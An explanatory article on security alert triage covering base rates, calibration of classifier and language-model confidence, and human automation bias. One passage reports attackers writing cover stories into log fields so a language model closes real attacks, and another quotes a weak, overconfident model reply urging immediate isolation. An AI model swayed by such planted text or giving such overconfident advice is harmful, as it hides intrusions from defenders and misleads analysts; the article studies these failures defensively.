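The search is useful because one of its possible results changes the decision. Of 1,000 alerts like this one, about 104 would be malicious and 896 benign, so escalating all of them would mean 896 needless escalations. If Luis checked first and closed those with a matching record, he would miss about 10 attacks and needlessly escalate 448 alerts, for a total cost equal to about 552 needless escalations. The check is worth making as long as it costs less than about a third of a needless escalation. But an intruder who could read the change records might time a theft to coincide with planned work, which would make a matching record weaker evidence.

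Luis also has to avoid recounting evidence that the classifier has already used. Suppose the outside address is on a list of known criminal servers, and the classifier gave the alert 0.92 partly for that reason. Luis notices the listing, decides that it is five times more likely if the alert is a real attack than if it isn't, and multiplies the odds by five. Counting the listing twice raises the probability from 10.4% to 37%, which is above the threshold for disconnecting the server. Naive Bayes classifiers make a similar mistake when they treat every feature as independent evidence, even though several features may reflect the same thing. Elkan notes that this usually makes their probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

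An analyst needs to know what went into the score to avoid counting the same evidence twice. At Sophos, for example, an analyst who becomes more suspicious because colleagues recently investigated the same account is probably reusing evidence already in the score.

Even new evidence can overlap with the score. The factor of five has to hold among alerts that the classifier scores around 0.92, not among alerts in general. If the classifier already gives low scores to most planned backups, the few that score around 0.92 may be unusual, and their change records may be less reassuring.

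### Testing thresholds in a simulation

In a January 2026 paper, Chowdhury and Tanvir argue that security tools should connect confidence scores to the costs of a decision. They trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a random forest on UNSW-NB15, and compared three ways of showing an analyst the results. In the baseline, the analyst sees only a verdict and escalates at a score of 0.5 or above. In the "misaligned" condition, the analyst sees the uncorrected score and escalates at 0.7 or above. In the "aligned" condition, the analyst sees a calibrated score, an uncertainty label and a recommendation to escalate at 0.0909 or above, the threshold when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

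| Classifier | Condition | Threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 0.0909 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
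| Random forest | Aligned | 0.0909 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that presentation can matter as much as the classifier and that aligned signals cut costs "by orders of magnitude". Compared with the baseline, costs fell by a factor of about 6 for logistic regression and about 15 for the random forest.

No analyst saw these displays. Software applied a threshold to each record, and the three "interfaces" were thresholds, one of them combined with calibration. When misses cost ten times as much as false alarms, a threshold near 9% should produce a lower cost than 50% or 70% regardless of what is on the screen, so the simulation can't show that the display caused the improvement. It also can't separate the effect of calibration from that of the lower threshold, because no condition applies the 9.09% threshold to uncalibrated scores.

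The uncertainty label makes no difference because it marks alerts with calibrated scores between 0.45 and 0.55 for escalation, and the aligned rule already escalates every alert with a score of 0.0909 or higher.

The misaligned condition isn't consistently harmful either. With the random forest, it missed 109 more attacks than the baseline but raised 4,353 fewer false alarms, so its cost was slightly lower. The assumption that analysts who see a raw score act only when it reaches 0.7 also needs testing on people. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study to do this with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but leave it to future work.

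The high share of attacks in the data is another problem. UNSW, the Australian university that created the dataset, lists 175,341 records in the training part and 82,332 in the test part. Attacks make up 68% of the training part and 55% of the test part, based on the counts in *Feasibility of Supervised Machine Learning for Cloud Security* (2018). Even the full collection of 2.5 million records, from which both parts come, is about 13% attacks, based on the figures in *Ensemble Classifier Design Tuned to Dataset Characteristics for Network Intrusion Detection* (2022).

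Chowdhury and Tanvir write that they used the test part but don't give the number of records. On that part, escalating everything would cause 37,000 false alarms and no misses, so it would cost less than the aligned logistic regression. The baseline classifiers would also have been wrong on 45% and 48% of records, little better than random guessing. Chowdhury and Tanvir may have used the larger part instead. On that part, the error rates would be 21% and 22%, and escalating everything would cost 56,000, more than either aligned classifier.

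A SOC shouldn't copy the threshold without correcting the scores for its own base rate. The aligned random forest raised false alarms on 32% or 49% of benign records, depending on the part of the data. If those rates carried over to 10,000 alerts of which 100 were malicious, the model would catch nearly every attack but needlessly escalate between about 3,200 and 4,800 alerts. If one missed attack is as bad as ten needless escalations, closing all 10,000 alerts unread would be only as bad as 1,000 needless escalations. The threshold formula would still be right, but the scores would be calibrated for a setting where most alerts are attacks.

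### When a score should decide

Much of what Luis did with the alert was arithmetic, which software can do for every alert in the queue. This is a serious argument for letting scores decide, and in a busy SOC, often nobody would decide otherwise. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At one minute each, about the fastest that Sophos's analysts work, 24,000 alerts would take 50 eight-hour shifts. In 2020, the SOC in the study began handling some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the addresses involved.

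Consistency is another advantage. A fixed classifier with a fixed threshold applies the same standard to the first and last alerts of a night shift, and a SOC can estimate its error rate from a sample and adjust the threshold. Newer tools aren't always consistent. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. When they resubmitted attacks that Jev had failed to escalate, it escalated them in 60% of its answers.

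In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Grove and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2000 from 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. If the same holds in triage, an analyst who overrides a well-tested score on instinct will usually make the decision worse.

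Meehl allowed for an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and someone then learns that he has just broken his leg, it makes sense to overrule the formula because it can't take the leg into account. Luis's change record is evidence of this kind. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that experts tend to see too many exceptions, so a SOC should check how often its analysts' overrides turn out to be right.

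Formulas also depend on new cases resembling old ones, and attackers have reason to make their attacks different. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained detectors on several families of web attack and tested them on a family left out of training. One such family was path traversal, in which an attacker asks a website for files outside the folders it is meant to share. Across ten training runs, the ModernBERT detector gave 37% to 60% of these attacks a less than 0.05 probability of being malicious. At a threshold that escalated 5% of benign requests, it escalated only 50% to 81% of the path traversal attacks, compared with nearly all of them when path traversal was included in training. A rule that automatically closed alerts below that threshold would have missed the rest, many of them with high confidence.

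A large cut in the workload can also come with too many missed attacks. In an experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviewed alerts and closed about 90% of the false positives. It also closed real alerts, which removed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks already detected from the analysts' queue. Only 55 of the 114 alerts counted in the results showed the model no sign of an attack. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as escalating an alert needlessly, missing even 12 attacks would be more than twice as bad as 55 needless escalations.

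Automatic decisions are easiest to justify for common types of alert whose outcomes the SOC has checked, where a wrong closure does little harm or other alerts would probably expose the same attack. Sophos's automatic closures, which the company samples for errors, come close to meeting these conditions. Automatic decisions are much harder to justify for new kinds of activity, for actions that are hard to reverse, and for alerts where the right decision often depends on information the tool doesn't have.

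The SOC can close some of those gaps. If change records regularly settle alerts like Luis's, the SOC can feed them to the classifier and recalibrate it. Luis would then have to stop dividing the odds by five, because the score would already account for the planned backup.

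## Language models that state confidence or read other tools' scores

A SOC can also give Luis's alert to a language model, a program that can search logs, read another tool's score and explain its verdict in ordinary sentences. If Luis asks the model how sure it is, it will usually give a number. That number doesn't come from the same kind of calculation as the classifier's 0.92, and it can be wrong in different ways.

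### Getting a number out of a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a model has by construction. They are easy to read if the model answers in one token, for example 0.92 for "malicious" and 0.08 for "benign". Longer answers are harder because the probabilities multiply. An answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a total probability of only 0.36, and adding more words would lower it further even if they were all true. The model may also split its probability between "malicious"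 and "hostile", which mean the same thing here. One way to avoid both problems is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True".

The easiest method is to ask the model for a percentage. The model writes "92%" as it writes any other text, and the figure need not match its token probabilities. Researchers can combine the stated figure with those probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes having the model begin a confidence value with "0." and reading the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit counts as the midpoint of its range, so 9 counts as 0.95. If 9 has a probability of 0.6, 8 has 0.3 and 5 has 0.1, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.88.

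A SOC can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. Four "malicious" verdicts in five runs give a score of 0.8. Five runs take five times as much computation as one, and, like the trees in a random forest, they can all make the same mistake.

Researchers haven't settled which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that favoured different methods (stated percentages, token probabilities and agreement), and shows that the best method can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers are the same.

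### How well the numbers track correctness

Stated percentages tend to be too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% right. Most were underconfident on easy questions, such as science trivia, and overconfidence was worst on hard ones. In one task, the models had to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and current age. When the guess had to be right to within a year, the average stated confidence was 34% and the true probability was just under 10%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this task, with an ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others. Overconfidence on hard questions is still unhelpful for triage, because analysts are most likely to want a second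 opinion on hard alerts.

The other methods have problems too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared all three on 50 difficult science questions, using GPT-4.1-mini. The rank correlation with correctness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability of "True". Fifty questions are too few to rank the methods reliably, but none of the correlations is strong. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) tested standard scores based on the token probabilities of a full answer and measured average ECEs of 0.33 to 0.42 on six mathematics benchmarks.

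A SOC that wants to keep its logs on its own systems may prefer a small model it can run itself. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Measurements on security tasks are scarcer. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on sorting 1,500 emails into phishing and legitimate. The models got 73% to 79% right, and their stated confidence had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.16 to 0.22. These figures are rough because the models saw only a summary of each email, such as the subject line and the number of spelling mistakes, and there is no record of how the dataset's creator decided which emails were phishing.

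Results are worse for threat intelligence, where a model reads long reports about past intrusions and lists the groups, vulnerabilities and techniques involved. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that showing a model worked examples raised its ECE on vulnerabilities from 0.28 to 0.35. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, repeated the task with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and the more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol. For vulnerabilities, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.84 to 0.94, compared with 0.16 to 0.21 for agreement across five runs. Strict marking was part of the problem, since about two-thirds of the errors were items that the report mentioned only as background, and the models invented almost nothing. Stated confidence was still far too high after Qian allowed for this.

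Agreement was useful for deciding what to review first. In every comparison on the test reports, the 30% of items with the highest agreement were right more often than the full list, by at least 11 percentage points. But agreement didn't show whether an item was true. Qian added one false sentence to each of 45 reports, linking the intrusion to an unrelated vulnerability. The two cheaper models accepted the false link in 96% and 100% of cases. They stated about as much confidence in false items as in true ones, and repeated runs reproduced the false items about 89% of the time, probably because the model read the same false sentence in each run.

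Intruders can plant sentences in the logs that a model reads, because logs record file names, web requests and other text that intruders control. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* simulated a system that closed an alert if the model called it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7. The model closed some real attacks, and it closed more when attackers wrote cover stories into fields they controlled. Raising the threshold to 0.9 and barring the model from closing alerts that other tools had scored as high risk together prevented about a third of these errors. The paper's final design, which also used better inputs and a newer model, sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts, so 80% of the detected attacks bypassed the model. The model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks left to it on three simulated networks, but it wrongly closed four on three new ones.

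An analyst reading the model's explanation may not notice any of this. In experiments that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, people generally overestimated how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence brought people's estimates closer to its actual accuracy. The questions tested general and academic knowledge, not security. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites similar research on office work, in which fluent help from a language model left people feeling that they understood a subject when they had learned very little.

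### Five ways to triage an alert, and what they missed

Triage is harder than answering a question, because the model also has to decide what to look up. In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues tested a model on triage by replaying four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a system that raises alerts and lets users search the logs. They sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, investigated each alert and either closed or escalated it.

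They tried five approaches. The simplest, Direct-Prompt, gave the model up to three searches and a single pass to decide. ReAct allowed five searches, with each result guiding the next search. Self-Consistency ran ReAct three times and took the majority verdict. Self-Refine had the model review its own decision. Chain-of-Verification had it write and answer checking questions before deciding again.

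Direct-Prompt did best, but it still closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Self-Consistency missed 54.2% and Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2%, although each processed more than five times as much text as Direct-Prompt. Self-Consistency takes a majority vote across runs, which treats agreement as a test of confidence, but the runs often agreed on closing a real attack.

Many of the missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Across the five approaches, 1,148 investigations closed an alert without finding a record, and 211 of them, or 18%, concerned attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so finding nothing was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. The model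 also searched no harder before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody would look at a closed alert again.

Self-review made decisions less accurate overall. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Self-Refine raised false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification cut the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. Self-Refine retrieved no new record for 74 of the 95 decisions it changed.

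### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides an investigation among four components. The Strategist chooses what to look up and, after at most five searches, gives a verdict, its confidence in that verdict and a list of the supporting evidence. The Executor, a program with no language model, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. The Adversary receives the evidence and the proposed verdict, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. The Judge then makes the final decision or requests another round, up to three in all. It can escalate an alert only if there is concrete evidence of an attack, and can close one only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was thorough enough to justify closing it.

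The Judge doesn't use the stated confidence as a threshold, which is useful because that confidence can be high when the Strategist is wrong. In one case, an account had logged in to its mailbox seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist called this an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins and no outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

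With GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Since 18.0% of the alerts were attacks, it escalated very few harmless ones. It cost about 11 cents an alert, which would come to at least $2,600 a day for the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied.

The argument between the components can't explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 93% of attacks, the same share as the full system. The Judge reduced false alarms, while the Adversary had no statistically clear effect. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from how the Strategist gathers evidence and treats empty searches.

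The test was also narrow. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and neither rule had fired on any harmless activity in the sample. Escalating everything from those two rules would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA's 218 with 12 false alarms. Nobody could have relied on this pattern in advance, but it makes the results depend heavily on whether a model treats failed web requests as suspicious. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording.

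They ran only AIDA, not the other five approaches, on a second recording with 337 alerts. It caught 19 of about 20 attacks and raised two false alarms. For the attack it missed, the Strategist's search returned only the original alert, and neither the Adversary nor the Judge detected that anything was missing.

AIDA's performance depended heavily on the model it used. F1 combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1. On the 300 alerts, AIDA's F1 was 0.95 with Qwen3.5 9B and about the same with GPT-4.1, but 0.78 with Gemma4 31B, 0.72 with GPT-OSS 120B, 0.66 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B. Attacks are far rarer in a working SOC than in this test. If only 0.01% of alerts were attacks, as in Yang and colleagues' data, AIDA's false alarm rate would mean more than a hundred needless escalations for each real attack.

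### When the model reads another tool's findings

A triage model often receives other tools' findings along with the alert, such as a classifier's score or a note that a file is safe. Liu and Gao studied whether language models check such findings. They used code instead of alerts because the right answer is easier to establish. Their test set had 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each with a version containing a security flaw and the repaired version. The models received the code with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, and had to classify each function as vulnerable or not.

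Some notes were true, while others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. One false assurance was that line 12 checked a value, which it did not. A model could have found every such error by reading the function. Liu and Gao collected 16,572 verdicts from eleven model configurations.

True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, which could be chance. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms were intended to lower accuracy, but on repaired functions they raised the same model's accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the claim that a check was missing led it to look for the check and find it. The model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%.

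Liu and Gao then recorded a prediction that seven more models would behave the same way, and on average they did. False assurances moved those models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", relative to true notes, and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points. One of the others, kimi-k2.6, classified nearly every function as vulnerable regardless of the notes.

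When Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat check each claim as a separate task, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The difficulty was getting it to check the claims while it was also judging the function.

Instructions weren't enough. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy on misleading notes from 64% to 82%, but on functions that Liu and Gao had held back, the gain shrank to 7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Printing the line of code that contradicted a note didn't help either. Leaving out the assurances made the model miss more flaws when the notes were true.

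Checking the claims in a separate request worked better. The model first compared every claim with the code, then judged the function in a second request that listed which claims had been refuted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not reduce its accuracy when the notes were true. Alibaba's qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. In development tests, hiding the refuted claims was less effective than showing them.

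None of the notes contained a confidence score, so any lesson for triage is an extrapolation. But a low score on an alert works much like an assurance that there is nothing to find. If the pattern carries over, a language model will accept a wrongly low score more readily than a wrongly high one, which will add to missed attacks, usually the more harmful mistake. A SOC that gives scores to a language model should therefore have it check the reasons for low scores as a separate step.

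### Does 92% mean the host is compromised?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published guidance on how their models should express uncertainty. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, say the model should mention uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. The model should place the doubt next to the claim, explain the reason for it and help the user check. It should use ordinary words instead of percentages unless the user asks for a number. The document ranks a confident wrong answer last, below giving no answer. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says they should express calibrated confidence and be open about what they did and didn't do. Both companies revise these documents, and neither wrote them with security alerts in mind.

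Suppose Luis asks a language model whether the 92% score on his file-server alert means that the server is compromised. A weak reply would be:

> Yes, that's very likely. The detection model gives 92% confidence that this activity is malicious. A large transfer to an external address at 2 a.m. is a classic sign of data theft. I recommend isolating the server immediately.

It is fluent, and it repeats the score as if it were a finding about the server. The mention of the hour and the outside address sounds like supporting evidence, but the classifier had probably used both already. It also recommends the action that would do the most harm if the alert were false. A better reply would be:

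> The 0.92 isn't enough by itself. It's the classifier's score for one event, the 2 a.m. transfer, and it doesn't measure whether the server is compromised. The vendor calibrated it on data where half the alerts were attacks. Here about 1% are, so the chance that this one is an attack is closer to 10%. I haven't seen the change records, and I don't know who owns the destination address or which account started the transfer. I'd check the change records first. If they show a backup to that address planned for tonight, the alert is probably harmless and you can close it. If they don't, I'd escalate it and find out which account was used before disconnecting anything.

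The model can give the 10% figure only if its input includes how the vendor calibrated the score and how common attacks are in this SOC. Otherwise its output should leave the figure out and state that it lacks the data to estimate how often an alert scored 0.92 is an attack on Luis's network.

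## Why people defer to a confident tool

Luis knows that a score of 0.92 doesn't settle whether an alert is real, and which records to check. On a busy night he may still accept the score without checking them. Researchers have proposed several reasons why people do this, some with much better evidence than others.

### A run of correct outputs

People learn how much to trust a tool by watching it work. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found in 2019 that people's trust in a prediction model depended on both its advertised accuracy and the accuracy they saw for themselves.

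Analysts are sensible to learn from experience, but a run of correct outputs is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. In the earlier table of 1,000 alerts, 20 of the 880 benign verdicts were wrong, or 2.3%. An analyst who checked 30 of those verdicts would have about a 50% chance of finding no mistakes. Most analysts would also check fewer as their trust grew. Wrongly closed alerts rarely come back, so an analyst who accepts benign verdicts without checking them may go months without seeing a mistake.

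### Attention elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed decades of research and proposed that complacency and automation bias both come largely from how people divide their attention. When an automated system seems reliable, people shift their attention to the tasks they must do themselves. If they notice no failures, they trust the system more and watch it even less. Noticing a failure interrupts this cycle. In the flight simulations behind much of this work, people missed many failures of an automated monitor while they had other tasks, but caught nearly all of them when watching the monitor was their only job. Both experts and novices were susceptible to complacency and automation bias.

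The model also explains how someone can look at contradictory evidence and still follow the tool, because people can look at a record without taking it in. Dana could open the equipment register, glance at the entry for the scanning server and escalate the alert anyway, even though a log of her clicks would show that she had checked.

SOC analysts divide their attention all day. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews with analysts ran over because the analyst kept leaving to deal with an incident. But the model comes mostly from tasks in which people watch a system that runs by itself, so it probably fits alerts that a tool has scored low or closed better than alerts that an analyst has to open and judge.

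### The first judgement on the screen

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or opinion a person sees or hears. In a 1974 example, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Analysts triaging alerts usually see the tool's score before they form their own judgement. When Luis reads the evidence, he already knows that the score is 0.92, so a large transfer at 2 a.m. looks like theft. If the score were 0.05, the same transfer might look like a backup.

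Experiments on AI advice often ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, and people then tend to stick to their first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a first answer cut the odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42%. Some of this resistance may have been justified, since more confident people are often more accurate. But participants were right only about 50% of the time after seeing the AI's answers, even though they knew it had been right about 76% of the time. These experiments may therefore understate how closely analysts follow a score they see first.

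### Confidence as a sign of accuracy

People often judge how accurate someone is by how confident they sound, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone reported in 2004 that people tended to prefer a financial adviser who gave extreme probabilities over one who was better calibrated. People seem to do the same with software. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues write in *Metacognitive sensitivity* (2025) that people often trust an AI's judgements more when it gives high confidence ratings, even if the judgements are inaccurate.

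Displayed confidence also affects how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which participants' confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's. If the same happens in triage, when a colleague asks Luis how sure he is, his answer will partly repeat the classifier's score.

Seeing a confident source make a mistake can make people defer to it less. In experiments that Tenney and colleagues published in 2007, an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. A SOC analyst can discount a tool's confidence in the same way only after learning that a confident verdict was wrong.

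### Volume, buttons and blame

Some causes lie in the job and the software. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, describe a trade-off in which SOCs adopt automation to cope with the volume of alerts, but operators can come to rely on it even when other information contradicts it. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 12 of 20 practitioners agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts. The practitioners who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in large enterprises whose SOCs had fewer than 20 analysts. Some SOCs also judge analysts by how many tickets they close.

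An analyst with 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. If searching the change records takes three minutes, the analyst can't do it for every alert, and accepting some scores unchecked may be the best use of the shift. This becomes automation bias when the analyst skips even the checks that would be worth the time. The survey shows that analysts are under pressure, but not how much the pressure makes them follow scores.

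Labels and colours can hide how uncertain a score is. A red "high" looks much the same whether it stands for 0.81 or 0.99. The labels also have no agreed meaning. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium.

Default buttons can make agreeing easier than disagreeing. In an online experiment on organ donation that Johnson and Goldstein published in 2003, 82% of people were donors when that was the default, compared with 42% when they had to opt in. A triage screen might similarly let an analyst accept a suggested closure with one click but require a written reason to escalate. Research software can also make disagreeing take more work. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan asked clinicians to rate their agreement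 with an AI's diagnosis. Those who agreed could move on, while those who disagreed had to choose their own diagnosis and give their opinion of the image.

Analysts may defer to a tool as much to avoid blame as for convenience. If an analyst closes an alert scored 0.92 and it turns out to be an attack, their manager will ask why they overruled the tool, whereas an analyst who closes an attack scored 0.05 can point to the score. Analysts at outside security providers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they worried about seeming incompetent or incurring fines. One engineer said that when analysts see suspicious alarms, "most of them are afraid not to raise them to the customer".

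That fear encourages analysts to escalate alerts, while ticket targets encourage them to close them. Analysts can cite a score to justify either choice, though the interviews don't show how often they do this. Accountability can also reduce this deference. In a flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000, people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions.

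### When analysts stop believing alarms

Analysts can also learn from experience to ignore a tool. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently raise an alarm when nothing has happened, and two disagreed. One practitioner found a single real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, but added that "we still have to look at them". Another found 50 in every 200. Alahmadi and colleagues warn that this tedious work can burn analysts out and eventually desensitise them, so that they stop reacting to alarms.

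Analysts doubted alarms partly because so many were false, but also because the tools didn't explain them. Many commercial tools gave a one-sentence description of an alarm and kept the detection logic secret. One incident responder couldn't have "really high respect" for an alarm that came without a reason. A lead analyst said that analysts were "pretty blind" without the content that had triggered an alarm, because they couldn't confirm whether anything bad had happened. Analysts had more respect for alarms that combined evidence from several sources. Their own SOC had often designed these alarms for the network it monitored.

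In 2019, however, Kokulu and colleagues had found that SOC staff didn't consider false positives a significant problem. The disagreement may be partly about terminology, since most of what analysts call false positives are benign triggers rather than tool errors. Among the survey respondents, six agreed that current intrusion detection systems are inadequate for detecting attacks, and seven disagreed. Analysts can therefore doubt most individual alarms without rejecting the system that produces them.

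The same learning process can lead people to defer to a tool or to disbelieve it. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss and colleagues found that about nine in ten people responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were real. This is a poor strategy when attacks are rare. If 10% of alarms are real and an analyst answers a random 10% of all alarms, the analyst will catch only about 10% of the attacks.

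One analyst can also develop both habits with the same tool. In the earlier table, a third of the malicious verdicts were wrong. Investigations would expose most of those mistakes, but the few wrong benign verdicts would usually stay hidden. The analyst would therefore learn to doubt high scores and trust low ones, and both habits lead to closing alerts.

### An experiment with logic puzzles

Interviews can't separate the effect of a tool's confidence from everything else about an alert. Fregosi and colleagues tried to isolate it in an experiment with 184 adults and 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw it again with advice from a simulated AI that had high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which was still better than the 26% or so that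 people in a pilot study solved by themselves.

Advice counted as calibrated on eight puzzles, where it was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It counted as miscalibrated on seven, where it was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five puzzles came with medium-confidence advice. Calibrated advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while miscalibrated advice raised it by 2 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

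Fregosi and colleagues measured automation bias in participants who had first answered correctly and then received wrong advice. They calculated the ratio of the odds of switching to a wrong answer to the odds of keeping the right one. A ratio of 1 would mean that people abandoned correct answers as often as they kept them. The ratio was 0.14 for calibrated advice and 0.46 for miscalibrated advice.

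| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
| Wrong advice | Miscalibrated (automation bias 0.46) | Calibrated (automation bias 0.14) |

Only wrong advice can produce this kind of automation bias, and the study counted wrong advice as miscalibrated exactly when it had high confidence. The study therefore can't separate the effect of miscalibration from the effect of high confidence. The value is 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice, and 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence advice, because each pair comes from the same answers.

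A simpler explanation is that participants followed confident advice more readily than hesitant advice, whether or not it was right. That would also explain most of the difference in accuracy, because confident advice improved accuracy when it was right and reduced it when it was wrong. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when confidence and correctness didn't match, since they rated calibrated advice as more useful than miscalibrated advice. But the ratings were close, at 2.21 and 2.09 on a four-point scale. The gap was much larger between high-confidence advice, rated 2.48, and low-confidence advice, rated 1.87.

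The study also applies the word "calibrated" to single answers rather than groups of scores. By that definition, every confident mistake is miscalibrated, even though a perfectly calibrated tool still makes some confident mistakes. Better calibration can only make these mistakes as rare as the scores imply.

Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so confident wrong advice always came with the same few puzzles. Participants may have been less sure of their own answers to those puzzles. The first three puzzles had no wrong or miscalibrated advice, because the researchers didn't want participants to distrust the system from the start. That early accuracy may have made participants more willing to follow the system later. Randomizing the confidence labels and the puzzle order would have dealt with both problems.

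People probably follow wrong advice more often when it looks confident. In triage, the effect should be strongest when the alert is hard to judge and the analyst can't check it quickly.

### When a score changes behaviour but not accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used a real model with well-calibrated confidence scores. They asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in 1994 American census data earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, while others saw no confidence score.

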